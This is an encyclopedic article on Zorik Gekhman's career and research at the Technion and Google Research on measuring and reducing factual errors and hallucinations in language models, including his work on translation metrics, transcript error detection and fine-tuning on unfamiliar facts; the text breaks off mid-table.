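# Zorik Gekhman: doctoral research at the Technion and work at Google Research on factual errors in language models

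## Education, jobs and collaborators

Zorik Gekhman is a computer scientist who studies factual errors in large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. He is a research scientist at Google Research and did his doctoral research at the Technion, the Israel Institute of Technology, under Roi Reichart. His research examines which facts LLMs have learned and why they still produce false statements. A model may give the same wrong answer because it never learned the fact or because it learned the fact but fails to produce it.

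### Career

Gekhman earned a bachelor's degree in computer science, summa cum laude, from the Technion and then worked as an engineer. On his personal page, he lists three years as a backend engineer at Microsoft Cyber Defense, building cloud infrastructure, and four years as a research engineer at Google Health Research, working on medical translation and transcription. He doesn't give dates for either job.

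Gekhman's first papers date from his time at Google and are on subjects close to his work there. In *KoBE* (2020), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues proposed a way to score machine translations without comparing them to a human translation. In *RED-ACE* (2022), Gekhman, Zverinski and colleagues built a detector for errors in speech transcripts. Both papers list Google Research as his only affiliation.

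By June 2022 he was at the Technion, and a campus address appears next to his name on *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* (2022), on which he and Nadav Oved were equal first authors. The paper studies conversations in which a user asks a series of questions about one document, and a later question may make sense only in light of earlier ones. Researchers had proposed several ways of feeding the earlier turns to a model, and most had reported a single benchmark score. Gekhman, Oved and their co-authors implemented six of these methods on the same language model, so that differences between underlying models would not affect the comparison. They then cut the training data to as little as 1% of the original, and tested the methods on unfamiliar subjects and on conversations in which some earlier answers were wrong. The methods with the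 best benchmark scores did surprisingly poorly when data were scarce or the subject changed.

Gekhman returned to Google Research as an intern during his doctorate. His internship work there led to *TrueTeacher* (2023), by Gekhman, Jonathan Herzig and colleagues, which presents a method for training models to check summaries against their source documents. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, also came from his internship work and examines what happens when developers train a finished model on facts that are new to it. His personal page describes a second, year-long internship with Herzig and Roee Aharoni as current, but the newest papers on the page are from 2024, so the description is out of date. An older Google Research profile that lists him as a software engineer is also out of date.

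In March 2025, Gekhman was listed under the Technion alone on *Inside-Out* (2025), by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, which tests whether models store more facts than they express. In February 2026 he was listed under Google Research alone on *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues. A month later he was listed under both on *Thinking to Recall* (2026), by Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, which is about why reasoning helps models remember simple facts. Little can be inferred from these affiliations about the terms of his job. The clearest evidence that he had joined the staff is a blog post of 24 June 2026, also titled *Thinking to recall*, which Gekhman and Herzig (2026) both signed as research scientists at Google Research. He therefore joined at some point between the internship and that date.

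### Basic concepts

The papers from 2024 onward use the term **pre-training** for the first and longest stage of building a language model. In this stage, the model processes a huge body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). After training on enough text about France, it should assign a high probability to "Paris" as the continuation of "The capital of France is", and in that sense it has learned a fact.

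Facts of this kind end up in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call them **parametric knowledge**, in contrast to facts that a user or a search engine places in the model's input. Gekhman and Herzig's example is the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Nobody can work out that year by arithmetic or logic, so a model without access to documents has to have it in its weights.

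**Fine-tuning** follows pre-training and uses chosen examples. In the supervised form that Gekhman studies, each example pairs an input with the output developers want, such as the question "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France". Developers mostly use fine-tuning to shape behavior, such as making a model follow instructions. The examples can also contain facts absent from the pre-training data, often unintentionally, because the people or models that write the answers draw on their own knowledge.

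The usual test of parametric knowledge is **closed-book question answering**, in which a model answers factual questions without documents or search. Calderon and colleagues use the example of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). If the input included a history of the band, the question would mostly test reading.

Even in a closed-book test, a model's answer depends on how its tokens are chosen. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one. **Greedy decoding** always picks the most likely token. **Sampling** picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. Suppose a model is asked for the profession of someone who is a journalist, and it gives "actor" a probability of 50%, "musician" 30% and "journalist"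 20%. Greedy decoding returns "actor" every time. Sixteen independent samples have a probability of 1 − 0.8<sup>16</sup>, or about 97%, of including "journalist" at least once.

In the 2024 fine-tuning study, the researchers asked a model what kind of work Scott McGrew does. Greedy decoding produced "film director" or "actor", depending on the worked examples in the prompt, while the sampled answers included "musician" and the correct "journalist". Whether such a model knows McGrew's profession depends on the definition of knowing, and much of Gekhman's later work is about choosing a definition that an experiment can use.

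The word **hallucination** has two senses in this literature. In work on summaries, it means a statement that conflicts with the source document, such as a report of three deaths from a fire when the article reports three injuries. In work on closed-book questions, it means a statement that conflicts with the facts of the world. The model in the 2024 study, for example, sometimes answered "Belmopan" instead of "Punta Gorda" when asked for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize. A summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake agrees with its document but is still false, and a summary that adds a true detail missing from the article is accurate about the world but not supported by the document. *TrueTeacher* concerns agreement with documents, and the later papers on knowledge concern the facts of the world.

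### The doctoral seminar

The Technion's announcement of *Understanding Hallucinations in LLMs Through Hypothesis-Driven Research* (2026) schedules Gekhman's doctoral thesis seminar for 30 July 2026 and lists Reichart as advisor. It does not establish that the Technion has awarded the degree.

According to the talk's abstract, hallucinations undermine users' trust in language models, and to reduce them researchers need scientific ways to measure a model's knowledge and determine why it makes factual mistakes. Many of the basic questions are hard to test, and each needs a controlled experiment that isolates the phenomenon. The talk was to follow three papers from research question to hypothesis to study design.

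The case for control is easiest to see from the alternative. Suppose that one chatbot makes more factual errors than another, and that its developers fine-tuned it on more new facts. The two chatbots probably also differ in size, in pre-training text and in a dozen details of training, so the comparison cannot single out the new facts as the cause. The three papers avoid this by changing one thing at a time:

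- *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, from the 2024 EMNLP conference on language processing, varies the share of unfamiliar facts in a fine-tuning set of constant size.
- *Inside-Out*, from the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), takes one set of candidate answers and compares how well a model's output probabilities and its internal states separate the right ones from the wrong ones.
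- *Thinking to Recall*, from COLM 2026, runs the same model with and without a reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer.

This kind of control limits the range of questions the papers can test. All three rely on EntityQuestions, a dataset of template questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each fact is a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as the Empire State Building, its location and New York City. Templates keep awkward phrasing from adding to the difficulty, and some relations have a single clear answer, which makes grading easier. But few people talk to a chatbot in templates. *Inside-Out* uses only four relations (a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author). Gekhman and colleagues kept four relations in *Thinking to Recall* but added SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000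 more realistic questions, which partly addresses the problem.

### Collaborators

Gekhman wrote most of his doctoral papers with Reichart's group at the Technion and a group at Google Research. The Technion lists Reichart as a professor in its Faculty of Data and Decision Sciences, where he directs the natural language processing group. He is also co-editor in chief of the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. Through him, Gekhman worked on several projects outside his main line of research. The bibliography dblp lists joint papers on how models perform when the subject area changes, on finding plausible explanations for what images show, and on whether language models can learn economic narratives from social media.

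At Google, Herzig has been Gekhman's most constant collaborator since 2023, co-authoring *TrueTeacher* and all three papers from the doctoral seminar. Aharoni worked with Gekhman earlier, co-authoring *KoBE* in 2020, when Gekhman was still an engineer. Google Research lists Aharoni as a research scientist in Tel Aviv. Idan Szpektor co-authored the 2022 paper on conversations with Gekhman and Reichart, and *TrueTeacher* with Gekhman and Herzig a year later. Szpektor describes himself as a principal research scientist and manager at Google Research who leads work on factuality and consistency, among other subjects.

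Hadas Orgad and Yonatan Belinkov, both at the Technion, brought the study of models' internal states to their work with Gekhman. Orgad was first author of *LLMs Know More than They Show*, which ML Anthology lists under ICLR 2025. Her co-authors included Gekhman, Belinkov, Reichart and Szpektor. Orgad and Belinkov also worked with Gekhman and others on *Inside-Out*, which attempts to define and measure knowledge that models hold but do not express. It cites the earlier paper as one of the few previous hints of such knowledge.

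Gal Yona, Eran Ofek and Eyal Ben-David work at Google Research. Google Research lists Yona as a research scientist in Tel Aviv who works on factuality and uncertainty. Her doctorate, at the Weizmann Institute, was on preventing discrimination in machine learning. They wrote *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with Gekhman and Nitay Calderon, the first author. Calderon had already worked with Gekhman in Reichart's circle. By August 2026 he was also a research scientist at Google Research, and he and Yona both have that title in their blog post on the paper's results, also called *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026).

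The table shows which of the nine recurring collaborators joined Gekhman on each paper.

| Paper | First appeared | At Google Research | At the Technion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KoBE* | 2020 | Aharoni | none |
| *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* | 2022 | Szpektor | Reichart |
| *TrueTeacher* | 2023 | Herzig, Aharoni, Szpektor | none |
| *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* | 2024 | Yona, Aharoni, Herzig | Reichart |
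| *LLMs Know More than They Show* | 2024 | Szpektor | Orgad, Reichart, Belinkov |
| *Inside-Out* | 2025 | Ben-David, Ofek, Szpektor, Herzig | Orgad, Belinkov, Reichart |
| *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* | 2026 | Ben-David, Ofek, Yona | none |
| *Thinking to Recall* | 2026 | Aharoni, Ofek, Herzig | Reichart |

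## Early work on evaluating translation, speech recognition and summaries

Before Gekhman studied factual knowledge in language models, he worked on measuring how well language software performs. His main papers from 2020 to 2023 tested models that are now several generations old, so the models' scores are mostly of historical interest.

### KoBE and machine translation

In 2020, researchers usually scored translation systems with BLEU, a metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human translation of the same text. Human translations are expensive and exist for only a tiny share of the sentences people want to translate. BLEU also penalizes a correct translation for using different words from the human one.

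KoBE needs only the source sentences and the system's translations. Software finds entities such as people, places and organizations in both texts and links each mention to a record in Google's Knowledge Graph, a multilingual database. If a Russian sentence mentions Москва and the translation has "Moscow", both link to the same record and count as a match. Gekhman and colleagues calculate a recall score by dividing the number of matches across the whole test set by the number of entity mentions in the source.

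A system could inflate its recall by producing too many entities, so the method includes a penalty. If the source has *s* mentions and the translations have *c*:

KoBE = recall × penalty, where the penalty is 1 if *c* < 2*s*, and *e*<sup>1 − *c*/2*s*</sup> otherwise.

A system that turned 100 mentions into 300 would keep about 61% of its recall score. The method also ignores entities left in the source language, because weak systems sometimes copy their input and the copied names would otherwise count as matches.

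The researchers tested KoBE on 18 language pairs from the 2019 WMT translation competition, checking how closely its scores for the competing systems followed human ratings. KoBE had the highest correlation among methods that use no human translations on nine pairs, and a higher correlation than BLEU on four pairs. For Russian to English, its correlation was 0.928, against 0.879 for BLEU.

KoBE was weaker than its nine wins suggest. On four of those pairs it had only one rival, and it won English to Chinese with a correlation of 0.216. For French to German the correlation was −0.785, so KoBE tended to rank the better systems lower. Results were generally weaker for translations into languages other than English, which Gekhman and his co-authors attribute to their entity-linking software. KoBE also ignores everything in a sentence except its entities, so it can't distinguish "France invaded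 Russia" from "Russia invaded France".

### RED-ACE and speech transcripts

Many companies rent speech recognition as a cloud service and can't retrain the recognizer, but they can run a second program over the transcript to flag words that are probably wrong. The recognizer often supplies a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each word, though the scores aren't reliable enough to use alone. In one audiobook recording, the recognizer transcribed "what matter about my shadow" as "foot doctor about my shadow". It gave "foot" a score of 0.56, "doctor" 0.97 and the correct word "my" 0.85, so any cutoff high enough to flag "doctor" would also flag "my".

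RED-ACE combines the confidence scores with the text. It builds on BERT, a 2018 language model that represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). Gekhman and colleagues sorted the scores into ten equal ranges, and the model learned a vector for each. RED-ACE adds that vector to the token's usual ones before BERT processes the sentence, so the model can interpret a score in light of the surrounding words. It then labels each word as correct or as an error. To get training data, the researchers ran Google's recognizer on audiobooks and compared the transcripts with the true text.

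The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged words that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong words that get flagged). On clear recordings, F1 was 66.7 for BERT with text alone and 70.0 for RED-ACE. On harder recordings, it was 66.2 and 71.1. Confidence scores alone gave an F1 of only 46.8 on clear recordings and 53.1 on harder ones. When they attached the raw score to BERT's output instead of its input, F1 barely changed from the text-only result.

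Even on clear recordings, RED-ACE missed 39% of the wrong words. It also can't flag a word the recognizer left out, as when "a very big cat" becomes "a big cat". An editor who checked only the flagged words would miss both kinds of error.

KoBE and RED-ACE may have grown out of Gekhman's job in medical translation and transcription. This is an inference, since their experiments used news and audiobooks rather than medical material.

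### Conversations about a document

In *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering*, Gekhman, Oved and their co-authors compared the six ways of representing earlier turns by measuring how much each improved on a model that received no history. Raw scores could be misleading, because a larger model with no history outscored many published methods on QuAC, the main benchmark.

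The best existing method on QuAC was PosHAE. To mark the parts of the document that answered earlier questions, it adds a learned vector to each word in them, using a different vector for each turn. The table compares PosHAE with simply adding the earlier turns to the input, and with MarCQAp, the paper's own method.

| Test | Adding earlier turns to the input | PosHAE | MarCQAp |
|---|---|---|---|
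| Full training set (about 80,000 examples) | +8.9% | +15.6% | +16.2% |
| 1% of the training set (800 examples) | −2.4% | −10.0% | +7.1% |
| Unfamiliar subjects, average | +11.4% | +4.6% | +19.6% |
| Some earlier answers wrong | +10.8% | +20.4% | +24.9% |

With 800 examples, PosHAE did worse than a model that ignored the conversation. The paper's explanation is that the model needs a lot of data to learn PosHAE's extra vectors during fine-tuning, and that the vectors then fit the training subjects too closely. QuAC provides plenty of training data and tests models on similar text, so testing on it can't reveal either weakness.

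MarCQAp also highlights earlier answers, but in plain text. It inserts a number in angle brackets at the start and end of each answer in the document, and the number counts back from the current question. The model needs no new parts, because the markers are ordinary input. With 10% of the training data, MarCQAp improved on the no-history model by 15.9%, while markers in random places improved on it by only 1.7%. On the full training set, its advantage over PosHAE was not statistically significant, so its main benefit was robustness. It can only highlight answers that appear in the document, which would be a problem if a conversation moved between several documents.

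### TrueTeacher

Summarization models often add statements that their source doesn't support. To detect this automatically, developers need a classifier for factual consistency (whether the document supports everything in the summary), and to train one they need labeled summaries, which were scarce in 2023. Researchers used models for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, but these had mostly learned from short sentence pairs. To supplement that training, researchers inserted errors into human-written summaries, for example by swapping names.

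Gekhman and colleagues give an example of a questionable label from Falsesum, an earlier method that edits human-written summaries to introduce factual errors. In a summary of a news story about a fire truck that sank into a "water-logged sinkhole", Falsesum changed "swallowed by sinkhole" to "swallowed by water" and labeled the result inconsistent, although the article arguably supports it. Even successful edits cover only the kinds of error the program can produce, and the human-written summaries it edits differ in style from those that models write.

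TrueTeacher uses mistakes that models make on their own:

1. The researchers fine-tuned five versions of the language model T5, the largest with 11 billion parameters (weights), to write summaries. The training examples came from XSum, a collection of news articles with short summaries.
2. Each version summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.
3. FLAN-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, served as the teacher. It received each article with a summary and answered yes or no to whether the summary followed from the article.
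4. A student model, also an 11-billion-parameter T5, trained on the labeled summaries together with ANLI, an existing inference dataset. It outputs a score for how likely a summary is to be consistent.

In one summary of the fire truck story, a firefighter had rescued the truck and its sinking had caused extensive flooding. An editing program would be unlikely to produce that combination of errors. Using T5 models of different sizes added variety, as the teacher labeled 68% of the smallest model's summaries inconsistent but only 14% of the largest model's. The process produced 1.4 million examples, about a third of them inconsistent.

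The researchers tested the student model on five datasets of human-labeled summaries from the TRUE benchmark. They measured its performance with ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen consistent summary gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, which is 50% for random guessing.

| System | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| T5 with 11 billion parameters, trained on ANLI only | 82.7 |
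| WeCheck, the best earlier single model | 83.0 |
| Ensemble of earlier systems | 84.8 |
| FLAN-PaLM, the teacher | 84.9 |
| Student trained on TrueTeacher data and ANLI | 87.8 |

The student model outperformed a teacher about 50 times its size and took much less compute to run. Gekhman and his colleagues suggest that it benefited from specializing in one task and from training on the kind of text it would later judge.

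They also compared TrueTeacher with four earlier ways of making training data, using 100,000 examples from each, all built from CNN and Daily Mail articles. On test articles from the same outlets, Falsesum scored 87.8 and TrueTeacher 87.9 when combined with ANLI. On XSum articles, Falsesum fell to 75.4, while a model trained on ANLI alone scored 85.0. TrueTeacher scored 86.0 and was the only method that improved on ANLI there. That test may have favored TrueTeacher, because the researchers had trained their summarizers on XSum, so its summaries probably resembled the test summaries in style even though the articles were new.

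TrueTeacher's realistic summaries and its more accurate labels both improved results. A checker trained on Falsesum's examples averaged 80.8 on TRUE, and 85.3 after FLAN-PaLM relabeled them. When the researchers trained on TrueTeacher's summaries but deliberately corrupted some labels to match Falsesum's estimated accuracy, the score was 85.5. With TrueTeacher's own labels, it was 86.4. Adding TrueTeacher examples in four languages also improved a multilingual checker on 35 of 45 languages.

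The main risk is that the student learns the teacher's mistakes. Language researchers with experience in the task checked 100 of the labels and found 89 correct. Ten of the 50 summaries that FLAN-PaLM had labeled consistent contained something the article didn't support, while only one of the 50 "inconsistent" labels was wrong. Random errors tend to cancel out over a million examples, but errors that are mostly in one direction can train the student to label too many summaries consistent.

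Gekhman and his coauthors prompted FLAN-PaLM to confirm each "consistent" label and discarded the example if it answered no. This removed 15% of the data and made the remaining labels about 5% more accurate, but the student's score fell from 86.4 to 86.0. They concluded that the student could learn well despite some wrong labels. The student also outscored the teacher on human-labeled summaries, which supports this conclusion, at least for news. They recommend checking the labels again before using the method on other kinds of text.

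### Later evaluation work

TrueTeacher gives each summary a single score, which doesn't identify what to correct. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs could list the individual errors. Here, a hallucination is a statement that the source document doesn't support, even if it is true. Gekhman and Yehonatan Peisakhovsky contributed equally and chose the order of their names at random.

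The team built a benchmark of 1,405 summaries with a written description of each error. The dataset they started from was unreliable, with errors in 128 of 500 summaries it labeled consistent. They then tested four LLMs from 2024. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 of 0.67 out of 1. Using TrueTeacher first to screen out consistent summaries did not improve the average F1.

The errors the models missed most often were true statements absent from the source. For example, an article reports that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary adds the asteroid's correct name, Ryugu. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suspected that the models missed such additions because they matched facts learned in training. They took true additions that GPT-4o had missed and replaced them with similar but false ones, such as a different British city in place of London. GPT-4o then caught 88.1%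 of the false versions, so the facts it had learned in training were interfering with a task that should depend only on the document.

Gekhman's next evaluation project was *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026). He is second author of the paper and co-wrote a Google Research blog post of the same title (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026). The researchers turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice and has two options. Ten people chose an option for each situation, and 25 LLMs gave their advice in free text.

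When people were evenly split, a model still gave the same advice in over 90% of its repeated answers on average. When at least 80% of people agreed, even some of the strongest models recommended the opposite in 15–20% of cases. In one situation, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland was ending in five minutes, and the user hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking. All 25 models rated themselves low on impulsiveness, but most chose the impulsive option more than half the time. The researchers had told the models to commit to one option, so the results don't show how often they would hedge without that instruction.

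### From checking outputs to testing knowledge

These evaluations compare an output with a source text, a reference answer or people's choices. RED-ACE also uses the speech recognizer's confidence, but only to predict where the transcript is wrong. None of these evaluations can establish whether a model that made a mistake had the knowledge to avoid it.

If a summary says that the spacecraft landed on Bennu, a different asteroid, a consistency checker should flag the name because the article doesn't contain it. It would do so whether the summarizer had never learned about Ryugu or had learned the right name and written the wrong one. More training data might help in the first case, while in the second the developers would need a way to get the model to use a fact it had already learned. To tell the cases apart, researchers need a separate measure of what the model knows. Gekhman had developed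 one, SliCK, for the 2024 fine-tuning study. It sorts facts by how often a model answers questions about them correctly.

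## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts it does not know

Suppose developers fine-tune a model to answer "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County". If the model learned nothing about this Benedict in pre-training, the example may teach it to answer such questions with any plausible place name. By 2023, several researchers had suggested that such training makes models hallucinate, meaning that they state falsehoods about the world. Gekhman and colleagues credit the conjecture to OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, language researcher Yoav Goldberg and others.

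### Sorting facts with SliCK

To test the conjecture, Gekhman and his co-authors first used SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) to identify which facts were new to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pre-trained. They asked the model each question from EntityQuestions with ten different prompts, each containing four example questions of the same kind, with answers. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones, so they used 170 answers to categorize each question.

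| Category | Rule | Example question and correct answer | Some of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes every time |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never correct, but a sampled answer sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
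| Unknown | No answer correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

About a third of the training questions were Unknown. The label is an estimate, since a model could store a fact and still fail to produce it in 170 attempts. The estimate was good in practice, since after fine-tuning on other facts, the models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected wording exactly. When the researchers checked 100 answers that didn't match, 90 were wrong, and the rest were paraphrases or were more or less specific than expected.

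Other researchers have adapted the method. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), a study of fine-tuning through a small set of added weights, drops the WeaklyKnown category and keeps the other three.

### The 2024 experiment

The researchers built training sets of 6,142 questions from 12 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a company's place of founding. They varied the share of Unknown questions but kept the size and mix of relations the same. The training and test questions shared no subjects or answers, so a model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pre-training. If it failed on a fact it had known before fine-tuning, the researchers counted that as a hallucination.

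They trained each model for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point it gave the right answer to every training question. They also tried early stopping, which keeps the version of the model that does best on a separate set of questions. That version usually came after 5 to 10 epochs.

The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones (the other three categories together). At the early-stopping point, it had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown examples from the training set barely changed accuracy. After 50 epochs, models trained on the full sets did much worse than models trained on the Known examples alone, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples.

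Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship with a linear regression on results from every epoch:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* is the share of the whole training set made up of Known examples that the model has learned, and *U* is the same share for Unknown examples. If half the training set is Known and half Unknown, a model that has learned only the Known half has a predicted accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. Once it has learned the Unknown half too, its predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%, slightly below the starting value of 36.9%. The regression accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86).

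The regression alone can't prove that the Unknown facts caused the decline, because a model learns more of them the longer it trains, and long training could be harmful for other reasons. The filtering comparison is better evidence, because models trained for 50 epochs on Known examples alone lost very little accuracy.

The researchers then trained models on one category at a time.

| Training examples | Test accuracy, early stopping | Test accuracy, 50 epochs | Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions, 50 epochs |
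|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The damage is clearest in the last column. Before fine-tuning, the model's greedy answers to these questions were correct with every prompt. After long training on Unknown facts, it got almost half of them wrong.

Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall results. Models trained on MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown examples did almost equally well on HighlyKnown test questions. On MaybeKnown test questions, with early stopping, the model trained on MaybeKnown examples answered 69.9% correctly, compared with 60.1% for the model trained on HighlyKnown examples. Training on facts that the model only sometimes answered correctly apparently helped it recall other facts of that kind.

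The harm also spread to seven relations that the researchers had kept out of training, including who founded an organization and who wrote a book. The regression for these relations was 36.2 + 3.2 × *K* − 3.0 × *U*, with an R² of 0.95. The largest drop was about 6 points, compared with 14 on the relations used in training. Learning where an unfamiliar town is located could therefore make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and his co-authors took this as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to answer without grounds.

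### Early stopping, filtering and "I don't know"

Early stopping is the remedy that takes the least compute, but developers usually train a model on many tasks at once, and each may have a different best stopping point. Filtering out the Unknown examples avoids this problem, but it takes 170 runs per question and removes examples that could teach a model to answer "I don't know".

The researchers therefore tried keeping the Unknown examples but changing their answers to "I don't know". With half the training set relabeled, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and it stayed there after 50 epochs. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

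The 2024 paper mentions that Meta had built such insights into the fine-tuning of its Llama 3 models. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), supports this by citing Gekhman and colleagues, along with an earlier paper, for the principle that training after pre-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Meta's team generated questions from passages in the pre-training data and sampled Llama 3's answers. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, the team had the model write a refusal to use as training data, which is closer to relabeling than to filtering. The citation shows that the paper influenced Meta's approach, but not how much the approach reduced hallucinations.

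### Other models and longer answers

The 2024 experiments used a single model and short answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main effect in three more models: Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested on other HighlyKnown facts. In the smallest model, test accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. When they left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The larger models ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

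Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely. In the smallest model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%. Training only on HighlyKnown facts also reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 16% to 5%, lower than when the training set included Unknown facts. Filtering training data to keep only the best-known facts is therefore not a safe default.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, independently tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They grouped facts by how often the original model completed them correctly. After training on 1,920 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 45.5% when trained on facts it had never completed correctly, 57.5% when trained on facts it had completed correctly in a quarter to half of attempts, and 53.9% when trained on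 facts it had completed correctly in more than three quarters. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same order, so the advantage of partly known facts isn't limited to PaLM.

They also found that, for every group of facts, the models did best with only 240 training examples. More examples tended to reduce accuracy even when the facts were familiar, so this result is harder to explain by unfamiliarity.

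Long answers are harder to study because one response can mix known and unknown claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the responses in a real instruction dataset into separate claims. To test whether Qwen 3 4B could recall each claim, they asked it five questions about the claim and sampled two answers to each question. They then trained the model on responses in which all, half or none of the factual claims were known, and asked it for biographies of 500 people.

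| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The model trained only on known claims made about 2,500 unsupported claims, compared with about 6,500 for the model trained on the half-and-half mixture. Much of the reduction came from its refusal to write about 214 of the people, although all three training sets contained the same number of refusals. It also made far fewer true claims. The results extend the 2024 finding to long answers, but they don't show the same straight-line relationship, since accuracy was almost the same whether half or none of the training claims were known.

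### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Developers sometimes want a model to learn new facts, so Kaplan and his co-authors borrowed a method called self-distillation from research on continual learning (training a model on one thing after another without losing the earlier ones). It has three steps:

1. Train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question-and-answer format.
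2. Save a frozen copy of the model as a "teacher".
3. Continue training on known and new facts together, with a penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from the teacher's.

Training minimizes the usual prediction error plus *λ* times this penalty. They used *λ* = 1. A higher value protected old facts better but slowed the learning of new ones.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried a simpler method for cases where a model needs to learn a task but no new facts. They updated only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. They froze the rest of the model, including the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and store much of the factual knowledge.

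| Training method (Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters) | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only | none included | 95.8% |

Self-distillation cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 with almost no effect on learning, and it worked about as well in the larger models. Attention-only training appears less dependable. The researchers report in an appendix that, in the larger models, updating the whole attention block didn't prevent forgetting, and they had to restrict updates to one of its matrices.

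They also fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally, and measured accuracy on 229 facts that the original model knew well. The model scored about 82% before fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning raised accuracy to 86.9%, but it then fell to 79.5%, only about six questions below where it began. Self-distillation finished at 85.2% and attention-only training at 86.0%. Self-distillation preserved the quality of the responses, and attention-only training reduced it slightly. The results support using both methods on ordinary data, but the test involved one small model, and the loss from standard fine-tuning was modest.

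### Why the model loses facts it knew

The 2024 paper gave a behavioral explanation, that the model learns to give answers its knowledge doesn't support. It left open whether a model that fails on an old fact has forgotten it or still stores it. Kaplan and colleagues considered two other explanations. The model might run out of room for facts, or new facts might interfere with old ones that it represents in a similar way.

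To compare them, they taught the smallest model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had city-like names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. With a million invented facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were city-like, but by only 0 to 4 points when they were random identifiers. If limited capacity were the cause, the losses should have been similar.

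The team then made the names less and less like city names by replacing one or two of their tokens with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity to measure how close the model's internal vectors for each type of name were to those for real city names. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

| Type of name (10,000 new facts) | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
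|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
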